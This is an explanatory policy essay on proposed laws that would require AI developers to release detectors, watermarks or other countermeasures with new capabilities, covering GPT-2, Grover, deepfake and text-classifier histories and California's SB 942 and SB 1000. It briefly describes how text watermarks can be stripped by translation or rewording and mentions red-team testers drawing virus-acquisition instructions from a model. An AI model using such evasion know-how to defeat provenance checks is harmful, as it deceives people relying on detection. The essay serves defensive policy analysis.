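# Should developers be required to release countermeasures together with new capabilities?

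## What a co-release duty is and why people propose one

A co-release duty is a legal requirement that a developer make a countermeasure available before or when it releases a capability that people can misuse. A countermeasure is anything that lets others prevent or detect the misuse or repair the damage, such as a detector, a software patch or an update to a screening list. Suppose a company has built a program that clones voices, so that it can use a short recording of someone to read any text aloud in that person's voice. Audiobook publishers and people who are losing their speech to illness want the program, but so do fraudsters. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, gives the example of criminals who cloned the voice of a chief executive. Under a co-release duty, the company could not sell the program until it also gave banks,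 phone companies or the public a way to recognise the recordings the program makes.

California and the European Union already require providers of certain content generators to supply a detection tool as well. Other arrangements are voluntary. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of a model that finds security flaws. Supporters want to end the pattern in which defenders start work only after attacks have begun. Critics reply that the developer may be the wrong party to build the defence, that the defence may go unused, or that it may help attackers more than anyone else.

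### Four choices that define the duty

Lawmakers who like the idea of a co-release duty still have to decide which capability triggers it, what countermeasure the developer must provide and when, and who must be able to use that countermeasure. Two laws that differ on these points can have very little in common.

The trigger can be a description of what a product does ("imitates the voice of a real person") or a stand-in that officials can check without testing anything, such as the cost of training. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing and liability, used cost, covering models that took more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source software. But in *d/acc* (2025) he thought it "overfitted" to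 its moment, because DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million and spending was shifting from training models to running them. A voice cloner would fall far below either threshold. A co-release duty therefore has to describe the capability itself, and someone has to test for it.

For the voice company, the obvious countermeasure is a detector, a tool that judges whether AI made a piece of content. Some detectors look for statistical features that generated content tends to have, such as an unusually predictable choice of words. Others look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator places in its output. To watermark text, the generator can use a secret key to split its vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, then favour one half too slightly for readers to notice. Anyone who holds the key can redo the splits and count the words from the favoured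 halves. In 200 words of ordinary prose, about 100 will come from the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million passages. Sound and images can be watermarked in a similar way, through tiny changes to the waveform or the pixels. A developer can also attach provenance metadata, signed information that records where a file came from and how it changed, though a screenshot or a re-recording doesn't preserve it.

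A law that requires only "a detector" sets no standard for the detector's quality. For bystanders, the important figure is the false positive rate, the share of genuine items that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a bank that takes 50,000 genuine calls a day would treat 500 honest customers as impostors. Coverage also matters, because a watermark detector recognises only the watermarks it has the key for. Someone who gets a distressed call that sounds like their grandson wants to know whether the voice is fake, whichever company's software produced it.

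If "together" means on the same day, a bank that first hears of a detector on release day will still need months to test it, buy it and connect it to its phone lines. This delay between a countermeasure becoming available and being used where people need it is called the adoption lag. A stricter duty would set an earlier release date for defenders. Software firms and security researchers have long worked this way under coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it, and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Defender-first access extends this approach to a whole capability by giving it to vetted defenders before general release.

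A co-release duty also raises the question of who may use the tool. If the company puts its detector on a public website, a fraudster can test fake recordings on it and use one that passes. If the company restricts the detector to banks, families can't use it at home. No choice of audience avoids both problems, and even a minor clause about access in the law is a decision about which problem to accept.

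### Countermeasures for others and safeguards inside the product

A co-release duty covers countermeasures, which are used by someone other than the product's user, often the person under attack. A voice-cloning company would not meet the duty just by making its program refuse to clone politicians and ask for spoken consent before cloning anyone else. Those safeguards restrain only people who use the program as the company sells it.

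*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argues for both safeguards in AI models and defenses for potential victims. Anthropic's models refuse to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which Nouri considers useful, yet the company's Claude Opus 4 still produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses when red-team testers played the attacker. More broadly, Nouri objects that companies competing for users spend far more on capability than on safety. Nouri proposes "defensive AI" that runs in the potential victim's own systems, such as a model inside a power grid's control system that has learned what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it.

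Safeguards are least effective on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, add a refusal overnight and close an account. It can do none of this once someone else runs the model on their own computer. That person can retrain the model until it stops refusing. If a step in the program that picks the words adds the watermark, they can delete that step. This is a problem for a co-release duty, because a watermark with its detector is the countermeasure a developer can most easily supply, and it is weakest for the models the developer controls least. Countermeasures that act elsewhere, such as a patch on the victim's computer or a check at a DNA manufacturer, do not depend on which model the attacker used.

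### Differential technology development

The idea that defences should come first predates the present AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, and no ban will be fully effective. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the technology is a self-replicating machine that can digest the biosphere. People can still influence, to some degree, how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors early, and warfare agents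 as late as possible. In nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defence systems "deployed" before many independent powers had the means of attack. A duty to release countermeasures on the same day as a capability would ensure only that they are available, not that they are deployed.

Bostrom restated the principle more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it concerns when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He mentioned research funding first as a way to influence these, and added "other policy instruments" in brackets.

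Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the principle into something closer to a method. They sort technologies by their effect on a given risk. Risk-increasing technologies cause the harm or make it possible. Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less damage, defensive technologies lower the risk without modifying that technology, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less danger. In the voice example, a consent check is a safety technology and a bank's detector is a defensive one. A stock of synthetic voices that resemble no living person would be a substitute, and quite a good one for audiobooks. Watermarks fall between safety and defensive technologies, because they alter the generator but protect people only when someone else runs the detector.

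According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the method requires the ability to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are "sometimes viable", and they present their approach as one way to generate policy options, which then need a wider assessment. The peer-reviewed version has a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), but the same substance.

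Buterin reached a similar position by criticising Silicon Valley optimism. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees that delay is very harmful, but argues that direction matters as well as speed and that profit-seeking alone will not steer technology in the right direction. He calls his alternative d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration, which means building technologies that make defence easier and choosing those that do not give power to a small group. Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others, while Buterin in 2023 put nearly all his emphasis on speeding up. The essay also separates cyber defence, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, from "info-defense", where they may not. For example, people agree that someone who empties a stranger's digital wallet is a thief, but they can disagree about whether an edited video is satire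 or deceit, and a detector does not resolve that disagreement.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that if very powerful AI is only a few years off, there is no time to build all the necessary defences, so someone must also slow down dangerous technologies. Buterin replied in *d/acc* by supporting legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. A co-release duty is a milder answer to the same criticism. It delays the risky product until the defence is ready, which gives the developer a commercial reason to build the defence quickly.

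### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for a co-release duty runs like this:

1. Some AI capabilities let people do harm that was beyond them before, or do it much more cheaply.
2. Once such a capability has spread, nobody can call it back, and a worldwide ban would leak.
3. For some of these capabilities a countermeasure exists or is within reach, and it prevents more harm the earlier people have it in use.
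4. The market supplies too little of it, too late, because most of the people it protects are not the developer's customers.
5. The developer can supply the countermeasure, or get someone else to, sooner and more cheaply than any other party.
6. A legal duty would bring the countermeasure into use in time, at a cost smaller than the harm it prevents.
7. So the law should require developers to release the countermeasure with the capability, or before it.

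Steps 1 to 4 are more or less differential technology development. Among its advocates, the market failure in step 4 has the widest support. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, for example, recast the whole problem of AI alignment as one of aligning a liberal society's institutions, "including, crucially, the market", with differential technology development, as he recalls in later notes (Nielsen 2024).

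Step 3 is open to doubt. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control and instead produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. He writes that there is no guarantee that defence will keep pace with offence. Where no adequate countermeasure exists, a co-release duty either bans the capability in effect or lets the developer comply by releasing something useless. Lawmakers would need to say which they intend.

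### From "build defences first" to "each developer must supply one"

Steps 5 and 6 do not follow from anything in Bostrom or in Sandbrink and colleagues. Differential technology development recommends a better order for developing the whole set of technologies a society is working on. A co-release duty assigns a task to one firm, and one can accept the recommendation while thinking that the task should fall to someone else.

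Defensive technologies can be developed without placing a duty on the firm that makes the risky product. Sandbrink and colleagues open with the example of climate change, where earlier progress on low-emission technologies reduces the damage. Solar power became cheap without a law ordering each coal company to invent a better panel. Buterin credits decades of public concern, which motivated engineers and led companies and governments to pay for research. Sandbrink and colleagues address a similarly broad audience of government research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies. Nouri gives most of the work to the state, and proposes research money through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the national laboratories, a public-private coalition to test the tools, and installation help for small utilities and school systems. Investors have also taken up the idea, and 80,000 Hours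 reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technologies after Buterin's essay.

There are nonetheless good reasons to place the duty on the developer. It knows about the capability first, often months before the public does, when a defence is most valuable. It may also have things that outsiders can't get, such as the watermark key, the unreleased model, unlimited examples of its output, and records of how customers tried to abuse it. An outside laboratory that wants to train a detector on a new voice cloner can't start until the cloner is released. The duty is also fair, since the developer earns money from the release while others, such as defrauded bank customers, bear the losses. Finally, a duty on someone else could speed up the defence, but only a duty on the developer can delay the release, because the developer chooses the date.

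A co-release duty does not, however, ensure that anyone adopts the countermeasure. The voice company can write an excellent detector and give it away, but it cannot install it at a bank. If the harm depends on what banks, hospitals or DNA manufacturers do, a duty on the developer does not cover the organizations that must use the countermeasure. The developer also has a conflict of interest. Its paying customers include audiobook publishers who would rather not have their products flagged, so it gains from a detector that misses a lot, and it is the party best able to build such a detector and make it look effective.

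Some defences can also be used as weapons. A tool that finds security flaws so they can be fixed can also find them for an attacker, and a list of dangerous DNA sequences used to screen orders could show an attacker which sequences are dangerous. Requiring developers to release such defences widely could therefore do harm. The forum essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests that some technologies might work only when used for defence, which would avoid this problem, but neither a flaw-finder nor a public detector has that property. A duty would also bind only the firms that the law can reach. Sandbrink and colleagues concede, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, that delaying a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless the field is led by one actor or a few that coordinate.

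Buterin considered the related question of who should pay when AI causes damage. Liability on users gives the most accurate incentive, because the user decides what the AI does. But a user may be anonymous or unable to pay, so a party with resources has to carry part of the liability. The developer and the company that runs the service are both easy to find and have real influence over safety. Buterin also suggests holding liable the owner of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophic attack. Owners who faced this liability would secure their machines whether or not a developer had sent them a tool. Applied to countermeasures, this reasoning would place the duty on the bank, which has to adopt them, rather than on the voice company.

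Step 5 is therefore convincing when a defence needs something that only the developer has, such as a watermark key or a few months with an unreleased model, but weak when the defence depends mainly on other people's equipment and habits. A law could reflect this by requiring the developer only to hand over the key or grant the access, leaving specialists to build the tool and the exposed industries to install it. That duty would be narrower and easier to defend than the one most people have in mind when they hear the proposal.

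### The offence-defence balance

Whether even a well-placed duty helps depends on how attack and defence respond to the same new technology. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Most of them treated it as a fixed feature of an era in which, for example, machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more, which is roughly what a cheap and powerful AI tool allows them to do.

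One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system contains N flaws. The attacker spends effort A on searching and the defender spends effort D, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The two search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

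that is, the flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these values:

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search more for flaws, the extra searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While each side is finding only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, and the attacker can exploit any that the defender missed. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

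The same formula shows why the order of access matters. If each side starts with an effort of 2 and a new tool doubles the effort of whoever has it, expected zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.4 when both sides get the tool. They fall to 1.2 if only the defender has it, and rise to 3.2 if the attacker adopts it but the defender doesn't. The case for giving defenders access first rests on the gap between 1.2 and 3.2, as does the worry that they will be slow to adopt the tool.

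The model ignores the time between finding a flaw and repairing it on every machine, which can be long. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day. Such overlap seems quite likely if both sides use the same AI model, and it strengthens the case for letting defenders run the model first. But they also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so finding them protects very little. The formula also implies little protection when the defender finds only a small share of the existing flaws.

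The defender does not always win eventually, either. That requires that a fully covered point is safe and that the defender can cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because each interceptor has some chance of missing, and too many interceptors in the sky would get in one another's way. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half of them miss, 5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 50 out of 100, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. A detector for cloned voices is more like the interceptor than the software patch. If it misses one fake in twenty, 50 of a thousand fraudulent calls succeed, and 5,000 of a hundred thousand, even when every bank has installed it.

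Shevlane and Dafoe reach a compatible view from a different question, whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often favours defence, because a vendor can write one patch and send it to every copy of the program. AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from that field, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the conclusion may not apply to AI. For example, voice cloning exploits people's trust in voices they know, which no vendor can patch. People can learn to hang up and call back on a number they already have, but they learn it slowly, and many only after losing money. Detectors help less than patches do, because they catch only some of the fakes and forgers adapt to them. Attackers can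 also use defensive research, since a paper that explains how to recognise cloned speech shows the makers of the next cloning program what to fix.

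## Detectors that developers released by choice, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI tried something close to co-release in 2019, years before the California and EU laws. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent text. It released only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions in May, August and November, and included a detector with the November version, the largest.

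### GPT-2 and its detector

In May 2019, OpenAI published samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, so outsiders could train detectors on the largest model's output six months before the public could download the model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built and tested its own detector. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not generate it, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector correctly classified about 95% of a test set containing 5,000 new passages of each kind, each roughly 350 words long, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was lower on shorter texts and passed 90% only at around 70 words.

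The result depended heavily on a setting that anyone running the generator can change. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws one at random, but the user can limit the draw to, say, the 40 most likely words. A detector trained on text generated with this limit scored about 99% on similar text, but only about 50% on text generated without it. Training on a better mix of samples recovered most of the lost accuracy, but an attacker could also retrain the generator. The accuracy of one cruder method, which used the probability that GPT-2 itself assigned to a passage, fell from about 84% to 76% after the team retrained the generator on Amazon reviews.

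OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector to help research, though it said that 95% accuracy was too low for the detector to be used alone and that publishing it would help adversaries evade it. By then, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2, so it is impossible to tell from this case whether the detector prevented any harm.

### Is a generator its own best detector?

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, made a stronger argument for releasing generators in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model that writes a whole news article from a headline. Readers rated human-written propaganda as more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it (2.42 out of 3, up from 2.19). The researchers then adapted several language models, including Grover itself, to detect Grover's articles. They trained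 each model on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones, and tested it on 8,000 more. Grover reached 92% accuracy, and the best of the other models reached 73%.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes Grover's advantage in detecting its own text to the words that a generator never picks. Grover drew each word from the most likely candidates that together made up, for example, 96% of the probability, and ignored the rest. Human writers sometimes use those unlikely words. If each human word has a 96% chance of falling among the likely candidates, the chance that all 200 words in a passage do so is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,500. A long passage without a single unlikely word is therefore probably machine-written. Detecting this requires identifying which words the generator would have treated as unlikely, and a copy of the generator can do that most accurately.

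Grover's accuracy in judging articles also depended on the sizes of the detector and the generator that wrote them. The table gives this accuracy in percent for three sizes of each, measured in parameters.

| Detector | Generator: 1.5 billion | Generator: 355 million | Generator: 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |

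A forger whose model is bigger than the defender's has a clear advantage. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping strong generators private would leave the public with little recourse against forgers, and they gave Grover to other researchers. They estimated that training the largest version cost $25,000, so keeping it private would not have stopped a determined forger for long.

If they were right, the developer would hold something that no outsider could replace, which would support requiring it to release a detector with the generator. But in the GPT-2 team's tests, RoBERTa, which is not a generator, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity did. On that evidence, outsiders need plenty of the generator's output, but not the generator itself, to build a detector, and a law could require developers to release samples instead of a finished detector.

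Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also tested Grover on text from a version of GPT-2 that they had retrained on extremist writing. Grover missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. Solaiman and colleagues point out that if a detector hardly ever flags human writing, it gives reasonable grounds for suspicion even when it flags only one or two percent of an account's posts. A platform that sees thousands of posts from one account can therefore use such a detector, but a teacher with a single essay can't.

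### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, a company that distributes content, led the largest early effort on video. With Microsoft, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit of technology companies and civil society groups) and several universities, it offered $1 million in prizes for the best detectors of face-swapped video. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest's 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 were fakes that Facebook had made by eight methods. The clips showed 960 paid actors who had agreed to have their faces altered. Earlier collections had used fewer than about 100 people, so a detector could learn the faces instead of the signs of forgery.

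According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The best scored 82.56% on the public test set of 4,000 clips, half of them fake. The organisers then ran the entries on 10,000 clips that no participant had seen, and Selim Seferbekov's model won with 65.18%. It had ranked fourth on the public set, so the two scores belong to different models. The scores may not be plain accuracy, since Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) describes both as average precision, a related measure.

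The unseen set mixed new clips made by Facebook with videos from the internet, and the organisers scored the two parts separately. They used log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Always answering "50%" scores 0.69, and a perfect model scores 0. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on Facebook's new clips and 0.66 on the internet videos, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 82% on the first kind and 52% on the second. It handled new actors well but did little better than guessing on videos made outside Facebook's production process.

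The best entries still ranked internet videos better than chance. Their area under the curve (AUC) was 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine video 73% of the time. Such a detector could help a forensic analyst who already suspects a video, but it is far too weak for automatic removal. Dolhansky and colleagues note that fewer than one video in a million on a real platform may be a deepfake. At that ratio, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine videos would flag about a thousand of them for each fake.

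Facebook published the dataset and worked with the winners on releasing their code. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said the company would use the findings to improve its existing detection system, VentureBeat reported. But Engadget wrote that the winning models themselves were unlikely to be used on Facebook soon.

### OpenAI's 2023 text classifier

On 31 January 2023, after weeks of worry in schools about students cheating with ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier to detect text written by its own and other companies' models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier correctly flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

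OpenAI disclosed the tool's weaknesses. It called the tool "very unreliable" on texts under 1,000 characters and recommended it only for English. It also warned that editing a text could defeat the tool and that the tool was sometimes extremely confident in wrong answers, and it advised against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. Fortune (2023) reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the method "will be wrong sometimes".

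Consider what those rates would mean for a university that checks 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. The classifier flags 26% of the 200 and 9% of the other 800:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 52 | 148 | 200 |
| Written by a student | 72 | 728 | 800 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

Of the 124 students whose essays the classifier flags, 72 (58%) wrote their own work. The classifier is almost three times as likely to flag an AI essay as a human one, but there are four times as many human essays, so most flags are wrong. Most flags would be right only if AI had written more than about 26% of the essays. An unflagged essay is also weak evidence of honest work, since AI wrote 17% of the unflagged essays, compared with 20% of all the essays. The classifier's error rates on a real university's essays could be higher or lower than on OpenAI's challenge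 set, and a disciplinary panel would have no way of knowing which.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch, citing its low accuracy. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), OpenAI gave the further reason that people were relying on the tool for consequential decisions despite the warnings. Universities kept using other detectors. Times Higher Education reported at the time that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin had run its AI detector on 65 million essays in three months.

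Withdrawing the classifier was probably the right decision. A law that required developers to release a detector with each new capability, but set no standard for its quality, could have forced the company to keep the classifier online until it had a better one.

### How the 2019 detector aged

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2023 classifier had an AUC of 0.66 on the challenge set, compared with 0.43 for what was apparently the company's older GPT-2 detector. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the older detector did slightly worse than guessing and tended to give human text higher machine-written scores than AI text.

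Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output against four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They took 1,992 human passages, including news stories, novel excerpts, reviews and résumés, and had each model write counterparts. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the genre and the model, and was mostly close to chance, because the detector had learned patterns in GPT-2's writing that the newer models don't share.

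Three commercial detectors did far better on the same passages, with AUCs of 0.96 or higher. One of them, Pangram, kept its false positive rate within 0.5% while still catching nearly all the AI text. In the university example, a detector that good would flag almost all of the 200 AI essays and about 4 honest ones, so about 98% of its flags would be right. Statistical detectors therefore become less accurate when nobody updates them, but AI text can still be detected. A duty that ends on release day would have produced the 2019 detector without requiring anyone to update it. None of the three companies makes the generators in the test, which weakens the case for having developers build statistical detectors themselves.

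### A classifier for one company's images

In October 2023, a month after adding the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a classifier that judged only whether a picture came from DALL·E 3. In its case study for Partnership on AI, OpenAI explained that the classifier, unlike provenance metadata, still worked on screenshotted or cropped images. But OpenAI let people use the classifier only with its permission, because the tool was new and the company didn't want to promise too much.

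In May 2024, about eight months after releasing DALL·E 3, OpenAI let research laboratories and journalism non-profits apply to be the first outside testers of its classifier for detecting DALL·E 3 images. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reported that the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly tagged fewer than 0.5% of images that no AI had made. It also flagged 5 to 10% of images from other companies' generators, which were errors too because it was meant to recognise only DALL·E 3 images.

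The classifier therefore had the same gap in coverage as a single company's watermark detector, and it could attribute the pictures it did flag to the wrong company. The public tool that OpenAI previewed in 2026 checks for watermarks and metadata instead.

### The watermark that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI already had a more reliable method for text. In autumn 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, devised a watermark that keeps the model's word probabilities and changes only the source of randomness. In a scheme of this type, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word, and the generator picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. A word with a probability of 30% is still chosen 30% of the time, so a reader sees no difference. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r,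 and the detector checks for this.

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested OpenAI's text watermarking tool. By August 2024 the tool had been ready for about a year and OpenAI had debated it for two, according to a Wall Street Journal report that OODA Loop excerpted. One insider told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI gave its own reasons in an August update to its 2024 post. It said the watermark was highly accurate and survived local paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. It noted that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations at scale.

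The newspaper also reported a commercial motive. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. In the same survey, 69% expected false accusations. In a separate survey that month, the general public supported a detection tool by four to one. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leadership worried "mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would leave for a model without a watermark.

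Aaronson agrees that users can remove the watermark with a little extra work, so the stated reasons were not just a pretext. But students who copy answers straight from ChatGPT haven't done that work, and they were the ones teachers most wanted to catch. The worry about non-native speakers was that readers would think less of them when the watermark correctly showed they had used AI, which a university could address in its rules. The survey recorded only what users said they would do, but it covered exactly the situation OpenAI faced. Willison, a software developer, concluded that with several capable models on the market, a watermark on one of them is ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

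A company that offers a countermeasure voluntarily can also stop offering it, so teachers had no say in the decisions to withdraw the classifier and withhold the watermark. That freedom let the company remove a classifier that was misleading people, but it also let the company keep back an accurate watermark that the public wanted and many of its customers did not. A rule binding all the large providers would weaken the commercial objection to watermarking, since customers who left to avoid a watermark would find one at the next company too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records the company's October 2026 announcement that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

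## The California and EU laws that require a detection tool

In September 2024, a month after OpenAI explained why it was holding back its text watermark, California enacted the *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942). It requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems make and to give the public a free detector. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, requires providers to make generated content, including text, detectable. Both duties began on 2 August 2026. These are the existing laws closest to a co-release duty for AI, but neither requires developers to give anyone a countermeasure before release.

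### The original California duty

SB 942 covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that the public in California could use and that had more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers had to hide a record, which the statute calls a latent disclosure, in every image, video or sound recording their systems created. The record had to include the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It also had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as was technically feasible. In practice, watermarks suit this last requirement better than provenance metadata, which is easily lost.

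The provider also had to run a free tool that anyone could use to check whether its system had created or altered a file. The tool had to accept uploaded files and links, and let other companies' software query it automatically. To protect privacy, the tool could not display personal information hidden in the file, and the provider could not keep the file longer than necessary.

Suppose the voice-cloning company had 1.2 million monthly users. It would have to hide a record in every recording and provide a tool that a bank's fraud team could use to check suspicious ones, by hand or through the bank's own software. But the tool would only have to recognise that company's voices, so anyone with a suspicious recording would have to guess whose program had made it.

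The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) show that early drafts of the bill would have made the guessing easier by requiring the state's Department of Technology to keep a public registry of providers, with a link to each one's detector. The early drafts also covered text and made a visible label compulsory. The legislature removed the registry and the coverage of text, and let users decide whether to add the label. Leaving out text spared students more unreliable essay checkers, but it also meant that California required nothing for the one medium in which OpenAI was known to have an accurate but unreleased watermark.

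The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue a provider for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. At one violation a day, a provider that never built a detection tool would owe about $1.8 million a year, plus the plaintiff's legal costs. That could ruin a start-up but be a minor expense for the largest AI companies.

California's requirement was originally due to start on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), enacted as AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026, when the EU's duty was also due to start, and added duties for other companies from 2027.

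### What SB 1000 changed

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, meant to correct it before it took effect, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed the correction, SB 1000, eight weeks too late, on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 became law immediately as chapter 861 of that year's statutes. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, ends lawsuits already brought under the old version if the new version allows the conduct.

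SB 1000's most important change was to delete SB 942's threshold of a million monthly users. Under SB 942, a company could launch a product without a detector and add one when the product reached that size, by which time many people might have misused it. The duty now applies as soon as the public in California can use the system. It also covers every small provider, including a student who puts a home-made image generator on a website. Such a provider can comply by sending users to someone else's tool, as long as that tool meets the statutory criteria and can read the provider's marks, and the provider's own interface links to it clearly.

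SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". Most of the criteria stayed the same, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new name is more accurate, because a provider appears to comply if its tool can read the hidden records that its own system writes, even if the tool can't recognise a picture once somebody has removed the record. The statute doesn't set a maximum error rate. The provider only has to collect users' feedback on how well the tool works and use the relevant feedback when trying to improve it.

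SB 942 already let providers limit access to the detection tool when they could demonstrate a risk to the security or integrity of their generator. SB 1000 kept this provision and also allowed limits to prevent "misuse of the tool for malicious purposes". A provider could therefore block someone who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of a fake to find one the tool doesn't detect. The limits must still be reasonable and the tool open to the public, so a voice-generation company would struggle to justify offering its detector only to banks.

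SB 1000 removes the visible label. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill for legislators, Becker argues that visible labels lead people to assume that anything without a label is authentic. This is a fair criticism of SB 942, which let each user choose whether to add the label, since a forger would choose not to. But people can easily make the same mistake with a detector by reading "no disclosure found" as "genuine", and SB 1000 does not require the tool to warn them against this.

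Becker also concedes in the analysis that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation", or even ordinary changes such as file compression. SB 1000 therefore makes the whole duty to embed a record conditional on technical feasibility, whereas SB 942 applied that condition only to the record's contents and permanence. But SB 1000 also extends the duty to content that the system altered, unless the change was minor, such as cropping or adjusting the colour, and requires the record to state whether the system created or altered the content.

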